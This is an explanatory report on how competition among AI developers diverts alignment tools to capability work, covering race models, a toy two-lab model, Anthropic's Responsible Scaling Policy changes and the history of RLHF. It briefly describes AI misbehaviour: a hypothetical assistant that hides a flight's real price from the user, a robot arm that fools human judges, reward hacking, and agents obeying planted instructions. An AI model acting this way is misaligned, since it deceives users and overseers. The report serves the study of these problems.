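# Competition between AI developers and the use of alignment tools for capability work

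## What alignment tools are and how they can be turned to capability work

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system act as its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Alignment researchers produce training methods, datasets, software for examining a model's internal workings and, more recently, AI agents that run experiments on their own. Many of these tools can also make a model more capable, so a company competing to sell the most capable model has a reason to use them for that purpose, whatever their makers intended.

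Researchers and companies have tried to prevent alignment tools from being used for capability work. Some keep a method unpublished, some limit who may use a model, and some limit what their own staff may do with a new one. Whether these measures can work depends on how the tools come to be used this way, and the people who argue about the issue do not always mean the same thing by "alignment".

### Basic terms

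Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of it. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) describe three points at which a developer controls such a model: the choice of text for the first large training run, the tuning that follows (called post-training), and the instructions and filters that operate while people use it. Post-training shapes both how a model behaves and what it can do in practice. For example, it gets a model to answer a question about train times, whereas a model straight from its first run may respond with more questions about train times because text on the internet often follows that pattern.

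Suppose somebody asks an assistant of this kind to book a flight for under 200 euros, and no such flight exists. An aligned assistant reports that, while a misaligned one books a flight for 260 euros and leaves the price out of its summary. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) adopts, as a first approximation, the narrow technical definition used among researchers, under which a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Because the definition concerns what the system tries to do, an assistant that searches in good faith but misreads the timetable has a capability problem rather than an alignment problem.

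Capability work is research and engineering that lets models do more, work faster or cost less. Teaching the assistant to read timetables correctly would be capability work, and so would halving the cost of each booking.

An alignment tool is any method, dataset, piece of software or AI agent built to study or improve alignment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on the pace of AI development, divides the products of safety research into methods for aligning models, seeing inside them and testing them. A simple testing tool for the booking assistant would be a set of a thousand impossible requests, with a script that counts how often the assistant admits that it failed.

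### Why the line is hard to draw

An AI assistant that hides the price of a flight is both untrustworthy and a bad product. Fixing this improves both alignment and usefulness, and there may be no fact about which of the two the fix was for.

Part of the trouble is that researchers use the word "alignment" in different senses. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several of them, including one in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks people give it. In that sense, aligning a model means making it better at carrying out tasks, which is no different from making it more capable. Defining alignment by what a system tries to do keeps the two distinct, since a system can try and fail, or be able to do a task and not try. But these failures can look the same from the outside, and a developer who sees only a failed booking may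 not know whether to fix what the system can do or what it tries to do.

The techniques overlap as well. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) classifies post-training methods partly by their goal. It lists supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a model on examples of good answers, under task performance, alignment and safety. The method becomes purely a safety method only when the developer restricts the examples to refusals and to material filtered by category of harm. So the same procedure and code can serve different purposes depending on the training data.

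Companies market alignment alongside capability. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it presented the model as both its most capable and its best aligned. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the share of misaligned outcomes in one of OpenAI's internal tests of computer use fell from 18.8% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with Astra. The figure comes from OpenAI's own test, but it does show what the company thought worth advertising. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the commentator Zvi, reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted, which limited its use to situations where the user could work around this weakness. The review rests on his impressions and other users' comments. If it is right, even a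 developer with no interest in safety would have wanted better alignment in that release.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might develop beyond human level, suggests that alignment difficulties may hold back capability because uncontrollable systems are of little use for automated research. On that view, solving an alignment problem removes an obstacle to capability work even if nobody reuses the method.

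However, some alignment work improves safety in ways that capability work does not. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, finds that capability and safety improve together only in part. How often an agent calls software in the correct format is largely separate from how often it obeys malicious instructions planted in its input. Training aimed specifically at safe behaviour reduced such vulnerabilities by much more than would be expected from a general rise in capability.

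*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers a reason. Mainstream AI research tries to show what a system can do and to improve its average performance, while alignment research has to bound the worst case and show what nobody can make the system do. For alignment, the 0.1% of test cases that a system fails are therefore more informative than its 99.9% score. Raising the share of the booking assistant's reports that are honest from 80% to 99% would please customers a great deal. Going from 99% to a guarantee that holds under deliberate attack might matter far more for safety but hardly affect sales.

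Competition probably favours alignment work that increases sales. Researchers use the term alignment tax, or safety tax, for the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a model aligned. The tax is negative when alignment improves performance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tests adding synthetic text to a model's first training run as a way to align it, observes that developers are more likely to use a safety technique when it is simple to add and reduces general capability only slightly. If so, the most widely used alignment methods will tend to be those that have a low alignment tax and those that are profitable, and the profitable methods are also the easiest to turn to capability work.

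Formal models mostly ignore the difficulty of separating safety work from capability work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for instance, assumes that a developer at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety research. The calculations require a split like this, but much of a real company's post-training could count as either.

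### Three routes to capability work

Diversion here means using a tool, result or resource for capability work when someone made it for alignment or promised it to alignment. This can happen in three ways.

Companies can use a published alignment method for capability work even when the researchers who developed it did exactly what they had planned. Suppose a university group publishes a way to train assistants to ask a question when a request is unclear, instead of acting on a wrong guess about what the user wants. A company notices that assistants that ask questions also finish more jobs. It builds the method into its next product to win customers, and its rivals do the same within the year.

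A developer can also turn an alignment tool to capability work by changing only its objective. Suppose an AI agent proposes small changes to a model's training, tests each one, and keeps those that lower the rate of false reports. Its owner could instead have it keep the changes that help the model solve more programming problems. The conversion may take an afternoon, and the company wouldn't have to tell anyone outside.

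A company can also divert resources from alignment to capability work. Suppose it promises its alignment team a thousand chips for a year, but in March a competitor releases a better model, and management borrows six hundred of the chips to finish its own. The alignment team gets less done, even though the company hasn't applied any of the team's methods to capability work. The company can divert researchers' time and the labour of AI agents in the same way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours cooperation over a race to human-level AI, argues that fierce competition gives developers an incentive to put most human and AI labour into capabilities and fending off adversaries, at the expense of safety research. The paper adds that a race can also reduce the time for safety work without diverting any resources. If a race halves the time between model generations, safety researchers have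 half as long to work with each generation before its successor replaces it.

These problems need different remedies. Withholding a paper can prevent or at least delay its adoption by other companies, but it doesn't address a changed score inside the company that withheld it. A rule on the internal use of models could catch the changed score if somebody checks, but neither remedy would return the alignment team's chips.

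### What would count as evidence

Anyone claiming that an alignment tool was diverted to capability work needs to show the tool's original purpose and its later use, and to estimate how much sooner the capability gain came as a result. A resemblance between a safety paper and a later product is not enough, because almost any alignment tool has some conceivable use for capability work.

The best evidence of a tool's purpose is a record from before the later use, such as the paper's stated aim, a budget or a public promise. Recollections are weaker evidence, because researchers and companies both have reasons to describe old work as safety work. A claim that a company turned the tool to capability work should rest on a training report, product documentation or staff testimony that ties the method to a capability goal. Adoption alone proves little, because a company that uses the method for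 asking questions to prevent harmful guesses is using it as intended.

The hard part is estimating the timing. If the company's own engineers were two months from the same discovery, the university's paper brought the gain forward by two months, however important the method later became. The size of a gain can at least be roughly converted into time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A method that added seven points would thus be worth about six months of progress among the most capable models. The conversion doesn't show whether somebody else would have found those seven points anyway. Estimating that requires looking at developers who lacked the method, or at independent discoveries of it.

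Even proof that an alignment tool sped up capability work would not settle whether the tool did more harm than good. That depends on how the months of acceleration compare with the added protection, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* concedes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

Diversion also differs from intended dual use, where the makers of a method wanted it to serve both ends or wanted competitors to adopt it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has built a strategy on competitors adopting its methods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies take up the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. The plan works when they do so to make their models safer. He also admits a tension, since a leading company has more influence on the others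 but being ahead accelerates the whole field. A capability gain speeds up the field whether or not it was intended, but the distinction matters when judging whether a restriction or promise has failed, because intended dual use has none to break.

Recent papers also call alignment methods dual-use in another sense. Ball and Hackemann warn that governments and companies can use them for censorship and manipulation, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many of them plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. Diversion is a different concern because it affects how soon developers get a more capable model, rather than what people do with an obedient one.

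### The competition in late 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lead AI development. All three released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were then tied at about 174 points on Epoch's index, according to Parekh's *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026). Earlier that autumn OpenAI had led by 166 to 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which is less than two months of progress at 14 points a year. Long leads seem to have ended. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year from March 2023, but as of July 2026 no later model had held it for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's measurements show Chinese developers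 further behind, by an average of seven months since 2023 and never by less than four.

Revenue can shift between developers almost as fast. OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025, nearly three times as much as Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* attributes the reversal since then to coding agents, AI systems that write software, where Anthropic's Claude Code pulled ahead. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026). The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks because, as Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026) explains, Anthropic books the full value of certain sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI books only its own share. Revenue also doesn't simply follow the general index. While OpenAI led that index in the autumn, Lee had Anthropic three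 points ahead on software engineering, and software engineers are the heaviest users of both companies' agents. These figures don't show how much revenue each month of lead brings, since discounts and the quality of the products around the models matter too. Still, several billion dollars a quarter can shift with an advantage in one kind of work, and Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

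## What race models predict when a safety tool also allows more speed

A company that expects safety measures to slow it down has a reason to cut them when a rival is close behind. Researchers study this incentive with simple mathematical models in which developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. The models leave out most of what happens in a real company, so their percentages aren't forecasts. But researchers can use them to work out how the danger changes when someone invents a tool that makes fast development safer.

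### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The last variable, µ, is the upper limit of the range from which the model randomly draws each team's capability. Skimping on precautions can decide the race when µ is small, but it gains a team little when µ is large, because capability then mostly decides the race.

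Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), and once µ reaches en every team chooses complete safety. With µ = 1 and full enmity, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, the risk disappears.

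More surprisingly, the race usually becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about capabilities. For two teams with full enmity and µ = 2, the formulas give no risk when neither team knows any capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both know each other's as well. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. When all capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if the runner-up is close. With low µ and low enmity, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team.

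Not all later models reach the same conclusion about secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms choosing how fast to advance and find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. This is presumably because a firm that holds back wants to see that the other is holding back too, whereas the teams in the 2013 model choose once and have no agreement to keep.

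Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include a safety tool, but one is easy to add. Suppose a tool halves how much precautions slow a team down, so that its score becomes c − s/2. Doubling every score gives 2c − s without changing who wins, so the tool has the same effect as raising µ from 1 to 2. For two teams with full enmity and no information, that cuts the risk from 50% to zero. A tool that lowers the alignment tax this way reduces risk, as its makers would hope, because teams gain less by skimping on precautions.

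### When cheaper safety fails to lower risk

A safety tool can also let a developer go faster at the same level of risk, so that the developer gains more speed from each unit of risk it accepts. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) uses a model to identify several conditions under which safety breakthroughs don't lead to safer AI systems.

Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains the model with a curve that shows the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk gets a more capable product, provided no disaster happens first. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve so that a product with the same performance is safer. However, the company can also use the breakthrough to build a more capable and riskier product than it would have dared to before, and it will be tempted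 to if its rivals can do the same.

Risk compensation is taking more risk because a safety measure has made each step less dangerous. With seat belts and bicycle helmets, it usually cancels only part of the benefit. Modeling Cooperation warns that competition between AI companies can cancel the whole benefit, so that a safety breakthrough known to every company leaves their products as risky as before.

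Risk compensation stops when companies can't go any faster. In the model, this limit is the performance boundary, the level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies at the boundary can't convert a safety improvement into speed, so the improvement lowers the risk. Safety breakthroughs may therefore help most when companies are reckless, because reckless companies are already at the boundary, while those that hold back somewhat for safety have room to speed up. In the group's worked example, small safety insights have no effect on total safety, which rises only once alignment has become cheap enough for companies to reach the boundary.

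A breakthrough can even raise the total risk, but only if it works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. A more important simplification for alignment tools is the model's assumption that a safety improvement doesn't push out the performance boundary, since many of these tools also make AI models more capable. Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation in that case too, though probably less than among companies far from the boundary.

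Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a low risk of disaster sustains perpetual racing between firms, while a high risk rules it out. If real companies behaved like this, a safety tool could, by lowering the risk, restart a race that they had stopped out of fear.

Giving an advantage to the more careful companies may not solve the problem either. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models subsidies and the price of computing power, finds that subsidizing safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably promote safety unless they are much more safety-conscious than their competitors.

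### A toy model with two labs

The following toy model is this report's own and doesn't come from the literature. Two labs choose speeds v and w. The first lab wins with probability v/(v+w), and if it wins, it avoids disaster with probability 1 − kv, where k is the danger of each unit of speed. Winning safely is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. The first lab therefore expects

v/(v+w) × (1 − kv).

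Going faster raises the first factor and lowers the second. The lab stops speeding up when the gain from one more unit of speed equals the loss:

w/(v+w)² × (1 − kv) = k × v/(v+w).

The labs are alike, so in equilibrium w = v, and the condition reduces to 1 − kv = 2kv, which gives kv = 1/3. Because kv is the probability that the winner causes a disaster, the risk is 33% whatever the value of k. A tool that halves k leads both labs to double their speed, and the risk stays at 33%.

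In practice, speed costs money for things such as chips and staff. If each unit of speed costs a lab c, the equilibrium speed becomes v = 1/(3k + 4c). The table shows how different tools affect this version of the model, starting from k = 0.1 and c = 0.05.

| Case | k | c | Speed of each lab | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Tool halves k, speed stays fixed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 10% |
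| Tool halves k, labs choose their speed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.9 | 14.3% |
| Tool halves both k and c | 0.05 | 0.025 | 4.0 | 20% |
| Tool halves only c | 0.1 | 0.025 | 2.5 | 25% |

The safety tool now helps, but less than a test at fixed speed would suggest. At fixed speed it would have cut the risk by 10 percentage points, but the labs' extra speed cancels more than 4 of those points. The last two rows cover labs that divert the tool to capability work. If they use it for both safety and capability work, and this halves the cost of speed, the whole safety gain disappears. If they use it only for capability work, a disaster becomes more likely than it was without the tool.

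The complete cancellation in the first version depends on assuming that going faster takes no extra resources and that only the ratio of the labs' speeds decides who wins. Both labs can then double their speed without changing either's chances. The number of labs and their enmity, as Armstrong and colleagues define it, affect the level of risk, but the tool doesn't. With three labs the risk is 40%, and with two labs and enmity set at one half it is 20%. Making rivals less hostile would therefore reduce the risk in this version, even though a better safety tool would not.

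The labs must also notice that the tool works and adjust their speed in response, but people in a race may not calculate so precisely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it also increased the participant's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The paper concludes that early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind can produce unsafe choices, and that participants' attitudes to risk don't fully explain those choices. This supports the idea that competition matters separately from the size of the danger. But the participants bore the risk themselves, whereas an AI disaster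 would also harm people outside the company, so the experiment may understate how much risk a company would accept.

An enforced speed limit stops labs from turning added safety into speed. If a regulator holds both labs to a speed of 2, the tool that halves k has its full effect and cuts the risk to 10%. The labs also gain, with each expecting 0.35 under the limit and 0.29 without it, because neither spends resources on extra speed that the other cancels out. The limit works like the performance boundary in Trager and colleagues' model, except that their boundary is technical, so a tool that makes models more capable can raise it, which isn't true of a legal limit. The limit needs to cover both labs. If only one keeps to a speed of 2, the other chooses about 2.7 and wins 57% of the time, although the overall risk still falls from 14.3% to 12%.

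### Whether a race weakens the research that should make it safe

So far this section has taken the safety tool as given, but a race also affects the work of developing it. Supporters of racing often argue that it helps. As *Against racing to AGI* reconstructs their argument, alignment researchers need the most capable models because results from weaker models may not carry over and because capable models can do some of the research. Slowing AI development would then slow alignment research too, so the extra time would bring little benefit.

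The paper uses a simple model by Carlsmith. A developer's safety range is the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and its capability frontier is the level it has reached. Safety research extends the range, while capability work advances the frontier. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. To keep it there, a developer has to measure both and stop when the frontier is about to exceed the range. The paper calls this ability to stop or steer development "capability restraint."

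Much safety research is useful only to a developer with this kind of restraint. A company can use a test for dangerous capabilities or an audit for hidden objectives to learn when to stop, but it gains little from knowing if it can't stop. Methods of containing a model that might be misaligned also depend on this restraint, because most researchers in the area expect them to work only up to a certain level of capability. A race weakens restraint, so it reduces the value of this research. It also gives researchers less time with each generation of models.

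The argument about shorter time assumes that other things stay equal, and they may not. If AI agents do most of the research, a company might fit as much safety work into three months with a better model as into six months with a worse one. That would depend on how much of the agents' labour the company still spends on safety under competition. The argument about restraint doesn't depend on how fast research goes, because even excellent tests won't help a developer that ignores the results.

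*Against racing to AGI* is mainly about states and presents their choice as a table of payoffs. If neither of two rivals races, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Supporters of racing would give each side 2 if both race, but the paper lowers this to 1 because of the added danger. Racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, so the lower payoff alone doesn't show that one side should hold back. The paper's case for holding back also relies on the claim that a rival isn't certain to race and that one's own conduct affects whether it does.

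Supporters of racing can reasonably reply that a careful developer that gets ahead can use its lead to work on safety before anyone catches up. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this. When all capabilities are public, a bigger lead makes the winner safer, and so does a less hostile rival. The leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to complete safety. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. With full enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, and with half the enmity it allows 0.6.

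A longer lead gives a developer more time for safety work, but leads are now short. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed its next training run by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Amodei considers even this delay substantial, because so little time separates the leading American companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. No American company leads the others by that much, so he asks for coordination between companies and governments.

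He does give the cautious leader one good argument, which is that a month of delay may be more useful late in the race than early. A pause in 2023 would have made little sense, he writes, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, while current models provide plenty of useful evidence. But the leader has to keep its lead until late in the race, and *Against racing to AGI* gives reasons to doubt that it can. Competitors can steal a model or train their own on its outputs, and catching up may be easier than pushing ahead. To stay in front, the leader would have to keep racing, which brings the dangerous period closer for everybody.

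### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic made a decision in February 2026 that offers a test of these ideas. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels". This implied that Anthropic would pause training or deployment if the measures weren't ready.

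If better safeguards had arrived early, Anthropic could have moved on to more capable models earlier without breaking its pledge. But the policy set a limit on the risk, whereas in the toy model competition determines the level of risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, removed the pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says Anthropic can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. Its reasoning is close to a race model's, in that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

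An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will hold back development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The obligation ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. This rule commits Anthropic to the cautious leader's strategy. Anthropic will also delay to match its competitors' protections if there is strong evidence that all those with comparable models have contained the risk. "Highly capable" here means roughly a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-level research teams in fields that matter for international security. Later revisions, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, kept the appendix.

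Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision by telling TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the new version. The company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the protections that more capable models would need might be impossible for one company to provide. The announcement also said that the old policy had worked at lower levels of danger, where it pushed the company to build, at a reasonable cost, better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic kept to the policy while safety was easy to provide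 and loosened it before safety became a heavy burden, much as a race model would predict.

Still, the old pledge was weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version extended this to any case where another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. They also report complaints that the company had let people believe the commitment was more binding than it was.

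They worry most that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Because a pause would have cost the company a great deal, it would have been a more credible warning to governments and competitors than a published risk report can be. They also fear that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will weaken their own without adding anything in return. Still, they agree that acting alone is a real problem, and on balance they prefer honesty about it to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They note that Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised regular risk reports, which cover some models used only inside the company.

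Anthropic's claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe is plausible, but it depends on how dangerous its rivals are. In the toy model, suppose two labs start at equal speeds and only one changes its speed. If that lab stops completely, the overall risk rises whenever the other lab's speed is more dangerous than its own, because the more dangerous lab is now certain to win. If it slows down only slightly, the overall risk rises only when the other lab's speed is more than three times as dangerous. The argument against a unilateral pause is therefore much weaker as an argument against a modest delay. The new policy leaves room for such a delay. Anthropic (2026) clarified on its policy updates page in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. However, it is no longer obliged to pause unless one of the conditions about competitors applies.

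Williams and Freund also conclude from Anthropic's reasoning that if no company can hold back alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds all of them. In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same.

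## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adapted it to modern AI systems in 2017, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT in 2022. Some people in AI safety regard RLHF as a clear example of alignment research speeding up commercial AI, but one of its main developers thinks the effect was tiny.

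### How the method works

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a number as its reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. This works well if a computer can calculate the reward, as it can with the score in a video game. Nobody has a formula for a good reply to an angry customer, but most people can read two replies and pick the better one. RLHF uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, whose scores serve as the reward.

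*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) explains how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT. OpenAI started from GPT-3, which could continue almost any text but often ignored instructions, and hired about 40 contractors. The work had three steps.

First, the contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, involves no reinforcement learning.

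Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses gives 6 pairs to compare, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and produces a single score. Its training minimises the preference loss:

loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, a is the response the contractor preferred, b is the one the contractor ranked lower, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) turns d, the difference between two scores, into a probability. E is the average over all comparisons, weighted so that a long ranking doesn't count more than a short one.

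If the reward model scores one response at 2 and another at 1, the difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the first. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor did prefer the first and 1.31 if not. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce this loss. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

Finally, the language model writes responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to maximise this objective:

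objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ E′[ log π(z) ]

Here y is the model's response to prompt x, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives this response. The model as it stood after the first step gives the same response with probability π₀(y|x). E is now the average over prompts and the model's own responses. In the last term, z is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, π(z) is the probability the model assigns to it, and E′ is the average over such passages. β and γ are the weights on the second and third parts.

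The β term penalizes the language model for drifting too far from where it was after the first step. The reward model only approximates people's preferences, so a language model trained against it for long enough can learn to produce responses that score highly but that people dislike. If a response has become ten times as likely as it was after the first step, the penalty is β × log 10, or about 2.3β, and the response needs roughly that much extra reward to offset it.

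The γ term is there to reduce an "alignment tax": RLHF lowered the model's scores on several academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing pretraining text back into the training recovered most of the loss.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

Researchers were training software on human preferences well before alignment researchers took an interest, and the formula behind the preference loss dates from 1952. Christiano, Leike and colleagues made the method practical for large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. About 900 such choices, made in less than an hour, were enough to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), its researchers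 spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick and got a less elegant flip.

OpenAI presented learning from human preferences as a step towards safer AI, because a simple formula for a complicated goal can reward behaviour that fits the formula but is not what its designer wanted. It also reported a failure in which a robot arm that was supposed to grasp an object put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the human judges to be grasping it.

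Christiano and colleagues hoped not only to improve safety but also to make reinforcement learning useful for real-world tasks. They began their paper by noting that it had mostly succeeded where a clear reward existed, and that removing this limit would "greatly expand the possible impact" of the technique.

OpenAI's researchers then moved from games to language models, first in small projects on writing style and summaries, and then in InstructGPT. In January 2022, InstructGPT models became the default in the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

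The results would have interested any company selling a language model. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have used only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The additional training took less than 2% of the computing power originally used to train GPT-3.

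Whether this is a gain in capability depends on what "capability" means. OpenAI said the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but users had trouble getting at. The small model didn't know more than the large one, but it was more useful. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment at the time than training larger models.

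The safety results were more mixed. OpenAI had asked contractors to put helpfulness first during training, even for potentially harmful requests, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final tests. The training made the model more obedient to both good and bad instructions. Compared with GPT-3, InstructGPT produced less toxic text when the prompt asked for respectful language, considerably more when it asked for toxic text, and about as much when it asked for neither.

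OpenAI trained ChatGPT on conversations using much the same method and released it on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. RLHF quickly became standard. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) discusses its use in ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's Claude, and *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* says that all the labs were using RLHF and its variants to align their models.

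### What developers built on it

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so researchers looked for substitutes. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., December 2022) describes one. The developer writes a list of principles, the "constitution". A model first criticises and rewrites its own answers to harmful requests using these principles, and the developer fine-tunes it on the rewritten answers. Then a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. The developer trains a reward model on these choices and continues as in RLHF. In the original version, AI feedback replaced human judgements of harmlessness, but people still judged helpfulness.

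Constitutional AI comes from alignment work. Its purpose was to supervise models with less human labour and to make them harmless without making them evasive. A developer that no longer needs a person for each comparison can also run far more comparisons, on any subject.

Other researchers simplified the training. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists several methods that followed RLHF. In direct preference optimization, for example, a developer trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Such methods make RLHF easier for anyone to use, whether for safety or for a better product.

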